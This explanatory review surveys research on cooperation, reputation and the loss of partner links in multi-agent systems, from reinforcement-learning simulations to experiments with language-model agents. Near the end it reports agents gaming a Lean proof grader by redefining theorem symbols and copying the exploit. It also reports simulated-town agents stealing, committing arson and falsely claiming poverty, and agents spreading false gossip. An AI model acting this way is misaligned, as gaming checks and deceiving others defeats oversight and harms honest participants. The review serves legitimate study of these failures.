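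These agents first learned whom to leave and then learned to cooperate. When Leung and Turrini imposed from the start the rule of leaving partners who defect (Out-for-Tat), cooperation grew faster, and more than 80% of agents cooperated by the end of training. The rule is easy to learn because an agent that leaves a defector in these simulations loses little and may meet a cooperator. Cooperators who find each other stay together, while defectors have to keep looking for new partners to exploit.

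Anastassacos and colleagues gave agents more choice. In each round, every agent saw everyone's last move and then picked a partner, who could not refuse. The agents first learned to defect, then to pick out cooperators and exploit them. They later learned to retaliate, and after about 15,000 episodes most agents played tit-for-tat and most encounters were cooperative. When agents were paired at random instead, they learned only to defect.

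For part of the training, agents that always cooperated earned more than those that played tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat agent that had just punished a defector looked like a defector itself, so fewer agents picked it in the next round. A reputation system that records defections without the reasons for them would penalise the agents that limit exploitation.

Agents need only a modest amount of information to learn to cooperate. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) let agents choose partners using only their own past dealings, and exploitation became the most common outcome. When one randomly chosen agent also watched each game and remembered what both players did, more than 90% of interactions in a population of 30 eventually became mutually cooperative. The people Melamed and colleagues studied cooperated just as much without such information,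 but they did not have to learn the game from scratch.

### Why agents have to differ

In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) worked out mathematically when an exit rule helps. In their model, each agent is equally likely to cooperate with any partner, and learning gradually changes its probability of cooperating. An agent receives *b* if its partner cooperates, and an extra *c* if the agent itself defects. A pair stays together only if both agents cooperated; otherwise each draws a new partner at random.

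Consider an episode of two rounds. Cooperating costs *c* each time, or 2*c* in total. In return, an agent that cooperates in the first round keeps any partner that also cooperated, and such a partner is more likely than a stranger to cooperate again. On average, this raises the chance of meeting cooperation in the second round by exactly the variance of the agents' cooperation probabilities (their average squared distance from the mean). Average behaviour therefore moves towards cooperation if

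*b* × variance > 2*c*.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 0.1, the values used in the paper's simulations, the variance must exceed about 0.067 for cooperation to rise. If half the agents cooperate 20% of the time and half 80%, the variance is 0.09 and cooperation rises. If the rates are 30% and 70%, the variance is 0.04 and cooperation falls. Longer episodes make the condition easier to meet. But if pairs always stay together or always separate, whatever the agents do, the model predicts that all agents will defect.

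This result weakens the inference from the two-agent experiment. Some agents must already cooperate noticeably more than others before agents can leave, though cooperation does not have to be widespread. Those who leave must also be able to reach the more cooperative agents. Identical agents start with no variance, but in the simulations they could still develop a cooperative group if they learned in large steps, because chance then made them different. An operator who deploys a hundred copies of one agent might therefore gain little from an exit rule at first, and could add a few reliably cooperative agents for the others to find.

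That advice is extrapolated from very simple agents. Most agents in these studies remember one move per partner, and they need thousands of episodes to learn what a language-model agent may know before it starts. They also go through a long period of defection or exploitation, which would be unacceptable on a platform with real customers. If the order of learning matters in practice, developers will have to get it right before deployment.

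Russell and colleagues also found that the opposite exit rule works equally well over two rounds. Under this rule, a pair stays together only if both partners defect. Defection becomes less attractive because defectors get stuck with each other. Cooperation can therefore rise even though every cooperating pair splits up after each round.

### What happens to the network

*Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks* (Fan, Leung and Turrini, 2025) came closer to measuring mass link loss. Its 100 agents learned how to play, whether to accept new links and which links to cut. Each agent started with links to all 99 others. Either agent could end a link unless it was either agent's last, and both had to agree to a new one.

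The average number of links fell sharply early in training and then levelled off. The whole population eventually cooperated when link decisions were as frequent as games, but cooperation stayed below 20% when links were fixed and every agent kept its 99 links. A safeguard that preserved the original links would therefore have prevented cooperation from recovering in this simulation. However, the agents had not chosen those links, so losing them was not much like losing established partners.

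Restricting agents' freedom to change links could greatly reduce cooperation. Cooperation was complete with at least one link decision for every five games, fell to about 40% with one for every hundred, and rose to about 95% with one for every thousand. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to the very sparse network that formed at that speed. *Q-Learning–Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (2025) likewise reports that moderate limits on rewiring suppressed cooperation, while fully adaptive rewiring increased it.

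Very fast rewiring is also risky. *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty* (Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, 2024) studied 1,000 agents with an average of 30 links each. As in the model of Santos and colleagues, agents copied successful neighbours' behaviour and a new link replaced every one that ended, but these agents also learned when to end links. Most adopted Out-for-Tat, but where defection was common, some learned to keep every link because a new neighbour would probably defect too.

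The researchers also made every agent use Out-for-Tat. When rewiring was extremely fast compared with imitation, the network broke up and left isolated pairs of defectors, although the total number of links had not changed. The defectors in each pair could not leave each other, because the rules protected an agent's last link, and they had no one else to imitate. Cooperation fell as a result. Introducing these agents to a cooperator would have helped them more than protecting their only link.

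Agents in these simulations could change partners without losing any payoff. *An Optimal Rewiring Strategy for Reinforcement Social Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) added a penalty for switching. Its agents play coordination games, in which both partners want the same outcome, so the work concerns the choice of partner and not the temptation to defect. An agent estimates each neighbour's value from that neighbour's past actions and takes the worst neighbour as its baseline. It estimates a stranger's value from how its current neighbours behave and from the range of payoffs a new pairing might offer. If the worst neighbour is worth 4 points a round, a stranger is likely to be worth 5, and the penalty for switching is 6, the agent should switch only if it expects more than six further rounds.

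Such an agent would drop a single partner that became unreliable. If all its partners became unreliable at once, it would expect strangers to be worse too, so it would have less reason to leave. This could slow mass departures after a general failure, but it could also keep agents with bad partners when better ones were available.

### Measuring recovery after a shock

Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, proposed a way to score how well a group copes with a shock. They define cooperative resilience as the ability of a group of people, machines or both to anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from and transform in response to events that threaten their joint welfare. To measure it, they run the same system with and without the shock and compare the two runs on some measure of welfare:

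*J* = (*t* + *F*·Δ*t*₁ + *G*·Δ*t*₂) / (*t* + Δ*t*₁ + Δ*t*₂).

The shock comes at time *t*, welfare reaches its lowest point Δ*t*₁ later, and the recovery period lasts Δ*t*₂. *F* is total welfare during the decline divided by total welfare over the same period in the undisturbed run, and *G* is the same ratio for the recovery. A score of 1 means that, overall, the group did as well as it would have without the shock.

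Suppose a shock comes at step 100, the decline takes 20 steps with *F* = 0.7, and the recovery takes 80 steps with *G* = 0.9. The score is (100 + 14 + 72)/200 = 0.93. If the same shock came at step 300, the score would be about 0.97. Scores are therefore comparable only when the quiet periods before the shock are equally long.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated orchard, where apples stop growing back if the agents eat them all. The shocks were changes to the environment and the arrival of agents that harvested unsustainably. The researchers report that the measure revealed aspects of resistance and adaptation that other metrics may overlook.

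*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) applies the approach to groups of people and of language models. It scores the supply of apples, the survival of trees, equality and how regularly agents eat, then combines the four scores with a harmonic mean, so one low score counts heavily. For example, three scores of 1 and one of 0.25 give 0.57, while their ordinary average is 0.81. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) uses four similar indicators. None of the indicators in either paper counts links, so a group that had lost all its links might still score well if its members could all feed themselves.

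The same method could measure link loss if researchers used the share of original links remaining as the measure of welfare. If 80% of links would have survived a month without a shock and only 40% survive a month with one, the ratio is 0.5. Unlike the share of links lost, this ratio separates the shock's damage from ordinary turnover. In a simulation, researchers can also run a version without the shock, but the operator of a live platform would have to estimate normal turnover from earlier months.

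## Controlled experiments with language-model agents

The simulated learners needed thousands of practice episodes before they dropped bad partners. Language models start with some relevant knowledge, because their training text is full of the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat and advice about whom to trust. To test an agent built on such a model, researchers describe a game in a written prompt, add a record of earlier rounds, and ask for the next move. They can change a single feature, such as what the record contains, and run the same population again, which the operator of a live platform can't do.

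Most of these experiments reveal little about links because the researchers decide which agents interact. Only two of the experiments below let agents end a link. Neither tracked which of the original links survived, so the share lost in each is unknown.

### Agents that keep or cut links

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a reputation system called RepuNet and tested it on 20 agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and started with no links. Ten had written personas describing them as rational and self-interested, and the other ten had personas describing them as altruistic and cooperative.

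The agents faced three scenarios, with five runs of each. The first was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs in the first section's table. In the second, residents of a hot region decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, which helps everybody but inconveniences those who join. In the third, one agent proposed how to divide the proceeds of an investment. If its partner agreed and invested, the money doubled, and the first agent could then keep to the agreement or take more than its share.

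RepuNet turns encounters into links in four steps, each of which is a question put to the language model and not a formula:

1. After an encounter, each agent writes a short judgement of its partner and a score between −1 and 1. If it already had a judgement, it revises it. It also keeps a judgement of how others probably see it.
2. It then decides whether it wants to deal with this partner again. A yes creates or keeps a link, and a no ends it. These links run one way, so it takes two of them to make a link in the sense used so far.
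3. If the encounter pleased or displeased it, the agent may gossip about the partner to a third agent. The listener rates how credible the gossip is, considering the gossiper's reputation and how much earlier gossip was doubtful, and revises its own judgement of the absent agent.
4. If the listener has already dealt with the absent agent, it decides again whether to keep that link.

Gossip can therefore end a link in RepuNet, but it can't create one between agents who have never met.

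Ren and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions. These are the shares of cooperative behaviour in the last five rounds:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Ren and colleagues' table shows that cooperation fell below 20% when they removed the whole system but not when they removed the reputations alone, although their text says it did in both cases. The runs with gossip but no reputations also varied widely, especially in the investment scenario, so their averages are rough. The table does support the conclusion that the agents' own judgements mattered far more than gossip, which added only two to four percentage points once agents had reputations to go by.

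The personas alone cannot explain these results. In the prisoner's dilemma without RepuNet, only 9% of choices were cooperative, so even if the altruists made all of them, they cooperated just 18% of the time. With RepuNet, 93% of choices were cooperative, so the self-interested agents cooperated at least 86% of the time. RepuNet also raised cooperation in this game with other models, from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

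Without RepuNet, cooperation was low in every scenario, but the network developed differently in each. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents formed only a few loose links. In the energy scenario, they kept linking with almost anyone, so cooperation collapsed without a loss of links. In the investment scenario, loose clusters formed and then disintegrated as agents broke their agreements. The networks may have differed because a neighbour who won't save energy does its conversation partner very little harm, whereas an agent that breaks an investment agreement takes its partner's money. Wang and colleagues found something similar in people, who cut links quickly only when a link with a defector was costly.

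The disintegrating investment network is the closest these experiments come to mass link loss, but the evidence is limited. Ren and colleagues show snapshots from one of the five runs and report no link counts, so it is unclear how many links disappeared, how fast, or whether the other four networks also disintegrated. With RepuNet, agents also cut links, but mainly with low-reputation partners, and the cooperative agents ended up in dense clusters.

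An automatic classifier labelled about 90% of the gossip in the energy scenario as positive, and the agents that others mentioned most had the best reputations. Ren and colleagues contrast this with people, who gossip more readily about bad behaviour. But most agents in that scenario joined the programme, so there was little bad behaviour to gossip about. If gossip stays mostly positive even when many agents misbehave, a platform that relies on it for early warning will get few warnings.

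In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) counted links in groups of eight agents running on small, freely available models. Each group played 16 rounds with the payoffs that Shirado and Christakis had used for people, so cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour. After each round, the software offered agents the chance to drop a neighbour or add a stranger.

Groups of eight agents always cooperated when they all ran on Mistral, and nearly always when they all ran on Llama 3. Both populations tended to gain links. Agents on Gemma 3 cooperated in 19% to 76% of cases, depending on the starting network, and their average number of links fell. Fardnia and colleagues conclude that defection leads to fragmentation, but they measured the number of links and how often an agent's neighbours were linked to each other, and neither measure shows whether the network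 broke into pieces.

The finding that cooperation was highest in randomly wired networks is also doubtful, because the number of links may have mattered more than their pattern. In the groups that mixed all four models, agents in the random network began with 2.5 links on average, compared with 6.25 in the most densely linked network. Each agent started with one dollar, and cooperating with six neighbours cost 30 cents a round. If those neighbours gave nothing back, the agent could cooperate for only three rounds before the rules forced it to defect. With two such neighbours, it could cooperate for ten.

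### Four mechanisms compared

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways to make cooperation worthwhile when agents can't choose their partners, using the same agents and games for each. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. They prompted every agent to maximise its own points.

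The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, and the player who named it also takes $2 from the other. Undercutting the other player by a dollar always looks attractive, so players who reason strictly would both name $2.

The simplest mechanism is repetition. After each round, the same two agents play again with probability 0.8, and they can see what happened in the last three rounds. An agent can then reward or punish its partner directly, for instance with grim trigger.

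Under the reputation mechanism, agents meet a random new partner every round and see a record of that partner's recent games. Tewolde and colleagues tried a short record, which covers only the partner's own games, and a longer one that adds the games of the partner's past opponents, of their opponents, and so on. In principle, the longer record lets an agent distinguish a partner that defected without cause from one that was punishing a defector.

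A mediator is a third party that makes decisions for agents that delegate to it. It follows a rule known in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, the rule might be to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. If both delegate, each earns 3 points. If one delegates and the other defects, the one that delegated earns 1, the same as if it had defected. So delegating never earns an agent less than defecting, and earns it more if its partner also delegates.

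A contract attaches enforceable payments to actions. Suppose both agents agree that anyone who defects on a cooperator must pay the cooperator 3 points. The defector then gets 2 points instead of 5, and the cooperator gets 3 instead of 0. Cooperating now earns 3 points whatever the partner does, while defecting earns 2 or 1, so even a completely selfish agent should cooperate.

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each proposed one, all of them voted, and the winning proposal applied. Tewolde and colleagues then put the results on a scale where 0 is what agents earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate:

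| Mechanism | Average with all six models equally common | Average after simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, shorter record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Theory doesn't predict the differences in the table. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the longer record, mediators and contracts can all sustain full cooperation among rational agents, provided that, for the first two, further rounds are likely enough. But it is also possible that everyone defects, so the differences reflect how well these particular models used each mechanism.

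One good proposal was often enough for contracts and mediators. Contracts did better than mediators in the mixed population largely because agents running on GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator even when delegating was in their interest. These agents did better when they had to accept or reject a contract.

Simulated selection shows what might happen if users kept switching to the models that earned most. It starts with equal numbers of each model and repeatedly increases the share of those that earn more than average. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, selection removes the agents that still cooperate, because the others exploit them, but when cooperating earns more, it removes the agents that fail to cooperate. The method needs a fixed payoff for every combination of models, so it could not be used for the reputation experiments, where partners change.

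The figures after selection look excellent, but an operator would reach them by replacing agents. Each replacement could end the departing agent's links unless its partners accept the successor. Selection also leaves fewer models in use, which could make a loss from a single shared cause larger.

The comparison between repetition and reputation bears more directly on links. Under repetition, an agent keeps the same partner, which is roughly the closest CoopEval comes to a standing link. Under reputation, it meets strangers who have records. The score is 0.59 under repetition but only 0.32 under reputation, even with the better of the two records. This suggests that if a shock broke most of a population's links and left agents dealing with strangers, cooperation might fall even if everyone's record survived. However, Tewolde and colleagues did not test this by breaking links during a game.

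### Why reputation worked in one experiment and not in the other

With RepuNet, agents chose to cooperate 93% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. In CoopEval, reputation raised agents' points less than a third of the way from the level under universal defection to the level under full cooperation across the four games. The difference between counting choices and counting points explains little of this gap. With CoopEval's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, each additional cooperator raises total earnings by the same amount, so the two measures agree in that game.

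Differences between the two studies are more plausible explanations. RepuNet's agents chose their partners, and half of them had altruistic personas. The studies also used different models and different kinds of record. A third experiment helps separate these explanations.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had self-interested agents play a game in which one agent could give up a small amount to provide another with a larger benefit. No pair met twice, so the recipient could not return the favour. After each round, the recipient could broadcast a message about the donor to everyone, in one of five tones ranging from praise to criticism.

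Without these messages, agents running on six of the eight models never gave anything. With them, the average rate of giving was between 60% and 100%, depending on the model. On GPT-4o mini, the main model in the RepuNet experiments, the rate rose from 36% to 99%.

So reputation can work among language-model agents even when they can't choose their partners and none of them are altruists. Partner choice and altruists may still have helped RepuNet, because Ren and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of either. Half the agents were altruists in every version, and no version kept reputations but removed partner choice.

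The choice of model is a weak explanation too. Ren and colleagues tested three models and Zhu and colleagues tested eight, and reputation worked to some extent with all of them. In CoopEval, all six models did poorly, with averages between 0.20 and 0.40 even for the shorter record. But no model appears in both RepuNet and CoopEval, so newer models may respond less to reputation.

The most direct evidence concerns the form of the record. Zhu and colleagues replaced the written messages with a 1 or 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the two signals. Even when told that 1 was good and 0 was bad, several models cooperated less than they had with written messages.

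CoopEval's records likewise contain only what happened, with no judgement of it. The longer record worked less well than the shorter one, and in a further test with the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation tended to fall as the record covered more rounds. Agents punished partners that had just defected, defecting on them at least 80% of the time. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Agents therefore gained nothing from a good record and had no reason to build one.

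Language models can use a simple record in some settings. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) showed agents a stranger's recent moves and a public score from −5 to 5 before a single round of play. Small models trained to reason step by step cooperated about 53 percentage points more often with high scorers than with low scorers. The difference was 37 points for models trained mainly to follow instructions. The agents had only one decision to make, and the score summed up the moves for them.

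Written judgements are therefore the most likely reason for the better results, but the studies also differ in other ways. CoopEval mixed six models, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative agents may be enough to spoil a reputation system for everyone. Zhu and colleagues report results for one model at a time. They also gave the future more weight in their main experiments, using a discount factor of 0.99, compared with CoopEval's 0.8 probability of another round. Zhu and colleagues found that giving generally increased as the future became more important. Tewolde and colleagues found the opposite for reputation when they varied the probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and could not explain it. Repeating CoopEval with written judgements in place of the lists of moves, and changing nothing else, would settle the matter, but none of these studies did so.

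When Zhu and colleagues told agents how many rounds there would be, gossip lost most of its benefit for agents running on reasoning models. These agents mostly refused to give, much as the people studied by Wang and colleagues stopped cooperating near the end. Agents running on some of the chat models kept giving.

Zhu and colleagues also tested false gossip by adding two agents that always defected, praised each other and spread false complaints about everyone else. On most models, the honest agents still earned more than the two liars, because they checked the gossip against their own experience and stopped giving to the liars. No agent in this experiment could cut a link, so the results don't show how many sound links false complaints might destroy in a system like RepuNet, where an agent can drop a partner because of a rumour.

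### Networks that agents can't change

Other researchers have kept the network fixed and tested whether its shape affects cooperation. In an early study, *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment in which people had cooperated more with fixed neighbours on a ring than with random partners. In the larger groups, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time, whatever the network or the rewards. In smaller groups, GPT-4 cooperated more with random partners than with fixed neighbours, the reverse of what people did. The prompts asked the models to pretend to be human, and both models are now very old, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that agents treat long-standing neighbours as people do.

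A much larger replication produced results that were more favourable on the surface. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) placed agents on two networks from an earlier human experiment: a grid of 625 positions with four neighbours each, and a network of 604 positions with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. Nine open-weight models produced very different levels of cooperation on the grid. A version of Llama 4 matched the human data most closely. Its agents' cooperation fell at first and then levelled off, as people's had, and the shape of the network made little difference to either group.

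The individual agents behaved much less like people. Their cooperation rates on the grid varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07 compared with 0.17 among the human players. They also followed different rules when responding to their neighbours' most recent choices. Making a fifth of the agents choose at random brought the fluctuations in cooperation on these networks closer to the human data, but the difference in rules remained.

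This lack of variety could matter a great deal for link loss. In the sports club example from the first section, members leave one after another because each has a different limit. If they all had the same limit, they would all stay or all leave at once. In the model of Russell and colleagues, the freedom to leave bad partners raises cooperation only if some agents are already more cooperative than others. A simulated population can match the human average and still poorly predict how a real network would lose its links. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues did not let agents cut links, so this is an inference from their results.

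In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) deliberately varied the agents by giving each of 50 agents on a small Llama model one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. In preliminary games between pairs, "feeling" types cooperated 76% of the time and "thinking" types 22%. Qiu then measured the share of links on which both agents cooperated in fixed networks. Over 20 rounds, this share was 48% in a regular network where every agent had four neighbours, 46% in a network with a few random shortcuts, and 37% in one with many shortcuts.

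The experiment is weak evidence for the tight groups that several theorists recommend, because Qiu's explanation fits only part of the results. Qiu argues that neighbours in the regular network are mostly neighbours of one another, so groups of cooperators can shelter there, while shortcuts let exploiters in. But by Qiu's own description, the regular network had the least clustering of all, with a coefficient of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for the network with a few shortcuts. The explanation is consistent with the fall from 46% to 37%, but it doesn't account for the regular network's first place.

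In another, more informative test, Qiu stopped showing agents how their neighbourhood as a whole had behaved, and cooperation fell from about 45% to about 25%. Removing the history of an agent's dealings with its partner had almost no effect. These agents seem to have followed the local custom and their assigned personality, and paid little attention to what a particular partner had done. Agents like that would be bad at choosing which links to cut, even if they were able to cut them.

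### What a few agents can do to a group

An operator may hope to prevent a collapse by adding a few dependable agents. Qiu found that the best-connected agents strongly influenced cooperation in a network of 50 agents where a few had far more links than the rest. Cooperation was 43.8% when personalities were random. Giving the five best-connected agents a warm, sociable personality raised it to 67.5%, while giving them a commanding, goal-driven one lowered it to 28%. Part of the effect occurs because these five agents take part in a large share of all the games.

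Jung and colleagues tested dependable agents without giving them special positions. In groups of five, every pair played ten rounds at a time, and the agents couldn't recognise partners from earlier matches. In some groups, the researchers instructed two of the five to be "resilient cooperators", to see how the other three would behave. The resilient cooperators were to cooperate by default, answer a defection with brief, mild retaliation, and then try to restore cooperation.

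In groups with resilient cooperators, the other agents cooperated 9 percentage points more on reasoning models, and 10 points less on instruction-tuned models, than in groups without them. Results for individual models ranged from a gain of 14 points with Qwen3-8B to a loss of about 12 with Llama 3.1. The idea of adding reliably cooperative agents for others to find came from Russell and colleagues' model, but in this experiment the other agents could neither identify them nor choose them as partners. The losses are still a reason for an operator to test the idea on its own model before relying on it.

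A simpler measure worked for one of the reasoning models, Qwen3-8B. Transcripts showed that it often defected because it calculated the expected payoff of a single round. Jung and colleagues added a sentence to its prompt saying that the best move in one round may not lead to the highest total score. The gap between its cooperation rates with generous and exploitative partners then rose from 53 to 80 percentage points. In mixed groups, cooperation rose and the first defection came later. The same sentence did not help Llama 3.1. A similar effect may explain an odd result from Fardnia and colleagues, whose agents cooperated 89% of the time when told to maximise their own wealth but only 65% with neutral instructions. The mention of wealth may have led the agents to consider future rounds.

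More recent commercial models also have habits that hardly change with the stakes. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues tested five of them in a game: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The game lasts ten rounds and has six players, who start with 40 units each. Every round, a player pays nothing, 2 units or 4 units into a common pool, which has a target of 120. If the group misses the target, a disaster wipes out everyone's savings with a probability the players know in advance. An equal share of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round. For a group that cares only about its average earnings, reaching the target is worthwhile if the risk is above one half.

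In groups that ran on a single model, four of the five models contributed roughly the equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four also contributed when there was no risk, although the money then achieved nothing. When Huynh and colleagues asked separately which strategy would earn more, three models mostly answered correctly and changed their answer with the risk, but still contributed about the same amount. A prompt that told agents to care only about their own payoff greatly reduced the pointless contributions for three models. With that prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

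A group of agents with fixed habits can be dependable until a different agent joins it. In experiments by Huynh and colleagues, groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target for their shared pool, but only 11 of 30 groups did when a Qwen agent replaced one of the six. Qwen agents typically paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, whether or not the pool still needed their money. When the other five agents had paid 100 units between them, the pool ended at 118, one payment short of the target. Groups of Claude or Grok agents tended to pay more than they needed to, so they could still reach the target with a Qwen agent in the group. The experiments did not study links, but the same weakness could affect an agent network that needs every member to do its exact share. Spare capacity would protect such a network, but it would require extra resources.

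Huynh and colleagues also simulated selection, with less encouraging results than CoopEval's. Within any one group, the agent that contributes least keeps the most. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection therefore favoured Qwen, and at a 90% risk of disaster only 47% of groups reached the target, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed new groups at random, selection favoured Gemini once the risk was moderate or high. Unlike CoopEval, this game had no mechanism that made free-riding unprofitable. An operator that replaces its lowest-earning agents might therefore do better to compare earnings across many groups, because comparing them within one group favours the agents that contribute least.

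## Long-running groups of language-model agents

Agents in the games above chose from a short list of moves. Agents that work together for hours or days on open-ended tasks can fail in ways that no such list covers. They can run out of resources, stop answering messages, or let a rule lapse because no agent is responsible for enforcing it. Any of these failures may look like social collapse, but not all of them end links, and a fix for one may not help with another.

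### Five simulated towns

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran five copies of a simulated town built by their employer, Emergence AI. Each copy had ten agents and ran for up to 15 days. The copies had the same map, roles, rules and starting resources, and differed only in their language models. Four used a single model each. The fifth had three agents on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini.

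An agent's energy runs down constantly, and the agent dies when it reaches zero. To recharge, it has to go home and pay in credits. It can earn credits by winning a vote for a grant, receive them from others, or steal them. The rules forbid theft, punching and arson, but the agents have tools for all three. If 70% of them agree, they can pass laws and add or remove agents.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
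|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 |

The crime figures come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's shorter account. The paper reports only 237 crimes in the mixed town, so the totals are rough.

Agents could also declare a relationship with another agent, such as collaborator, best friend or rival. Ten agents can make 90 such declarations, nine each. Agents in the Gemini town made 48% of them, compared with 38% in the mixed town, 36% in the Claude town and 1% in the GPT-5-mini town. The measure includes every relationship an agent ever declared, so it can't fall and doesn't show how many relationships lasted.

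The deaths set a minimum for the number of relationships lost. The mixed town had about 34 declared relationships, and its three survivors could have had at most six among themselves, so at least 28 of the 34, or 82%, had lost one or both parties by the end. Some of these were rivalries that nobody would miss, but this was still a mass loss of standing relationships, caused by agents dying rather than choosing to leave one another.

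In the model of Cavaliere and colleagues, a departing member also takes all its links with it, but a newcomer replaces it. No town gained a newcomer. The survivors in the mixed town voted to create one, called Lux, and spent days preparing a welcome for it. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared.

The two towns that died out needed different remedies. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, cast no votes and, according to Emergence AI, failed to do what they needed to do to survive. Automatic recharging might have saved them, but neither ostracism nor a reputation system would have. In the Grok town, the rules failed first. One agent punched another within hours of the start, the victim hit back at once, and theft followed little more than an hour later. Theft and arson may also have contributed to deaths there, because an agent with no credits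 or a burning home can't recharge. The rules failed in the Gemini town as well, but all ten agents lived, so their relationships could at least have continued.

In the mixed town, two Gemini agents named Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's count. Isolating those two might have prevented most of the damage, but they would have been hard to pick out in advance. The third Gemini agent committed only three crimes, although its role description included an instruction to manufacture conflict.

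The Claude agents were peaceful in their own town but committed three offences in the mixed one, an act of intimidation and two thefts. In the logs that Akkil and colleagues describe, one agent, Kade, committed all three. Its target was Flora, which had twice burned down Kade's home and the public library. Emergence AI suggests that the Claude agents learned coercion from their neighbours, but Kade's offences look more like retaliation than imitation. Retaliation could also explain why crimes fell from 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one, since fewer of their neighbours there would hit back. Akkil and colleagues attribute the fall to the calmer norms of the surrounding population.

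This is a developer's study of its own platform, and the figures for each town come from one run that the company chose as representative of several. Agents had to keep up their "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to do so, just before a statement that physical violence is criminal. This probably raised the level of crime, but it can't explain the differences between the five towns, because they all had the same prompts.

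Emergence AI's results don't fit well with its claim that agent societies either coordinate fully or collapse at once. The mixed town ended with three survivors, and crime in the Gemini town rose steadily for 15 days without any collapse. The Claude town had no crimes and no deaths, although Shaastra's magazine feature *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) says that "the result each time was chaos". The Claude town's main fault was that its agents begged for credits while falsely claiming to have none, with 18 verified cases, more than in any other town.

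Akkil and colleagues conclude that a platform should make forbidden actions impossible instead of relying on a prompt that forbids them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) tested this in another simulated society, where the software blocked criminal actions and punished an offence only if a log proved it. Both measures worked while the platform's host was honest. A dishonest host that controls the only log could have innocent agents punished, which would cut good links in a system that enforces ostracism.

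### A loophole in a shared library

In a Google DeepMind study, a way of cheating spread because other agents could see it, rather than from victim to victim as violence did in the Grok town. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes the study in detail. The researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. The agents could send messages, post on a public board and read a shared library, to which the platform automatically added every proof that its grader accepted.

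The agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first hour. Then one of them discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which could turn a hard statement into a trivial one. The text of the theorem stayed the same, so the grader did not detect the change. Other agents found the fake proofs in the library and copied the method, and in less than half an hour the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

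Nine agents exploited the flaw from the start, and five more did so after first refusing. Each problem went permanently to whichever agent submitted first, so honest agents lost problems they were still working on. According to the technology site tbreak, one of the five had tried to beat the cheaters with mathematics alone, and began exploiting the flaw after another agent submitted before it did.

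Another 24 agents objected, although nobody had asked them to police the group. They audited the library, warned others, demanded disqualifications and organised a boycott. One documented the flaw, reported it and left the simulation. But the objectors could not withdraw a proof or reopen a problem, and nobody read their complaints until the run ended.

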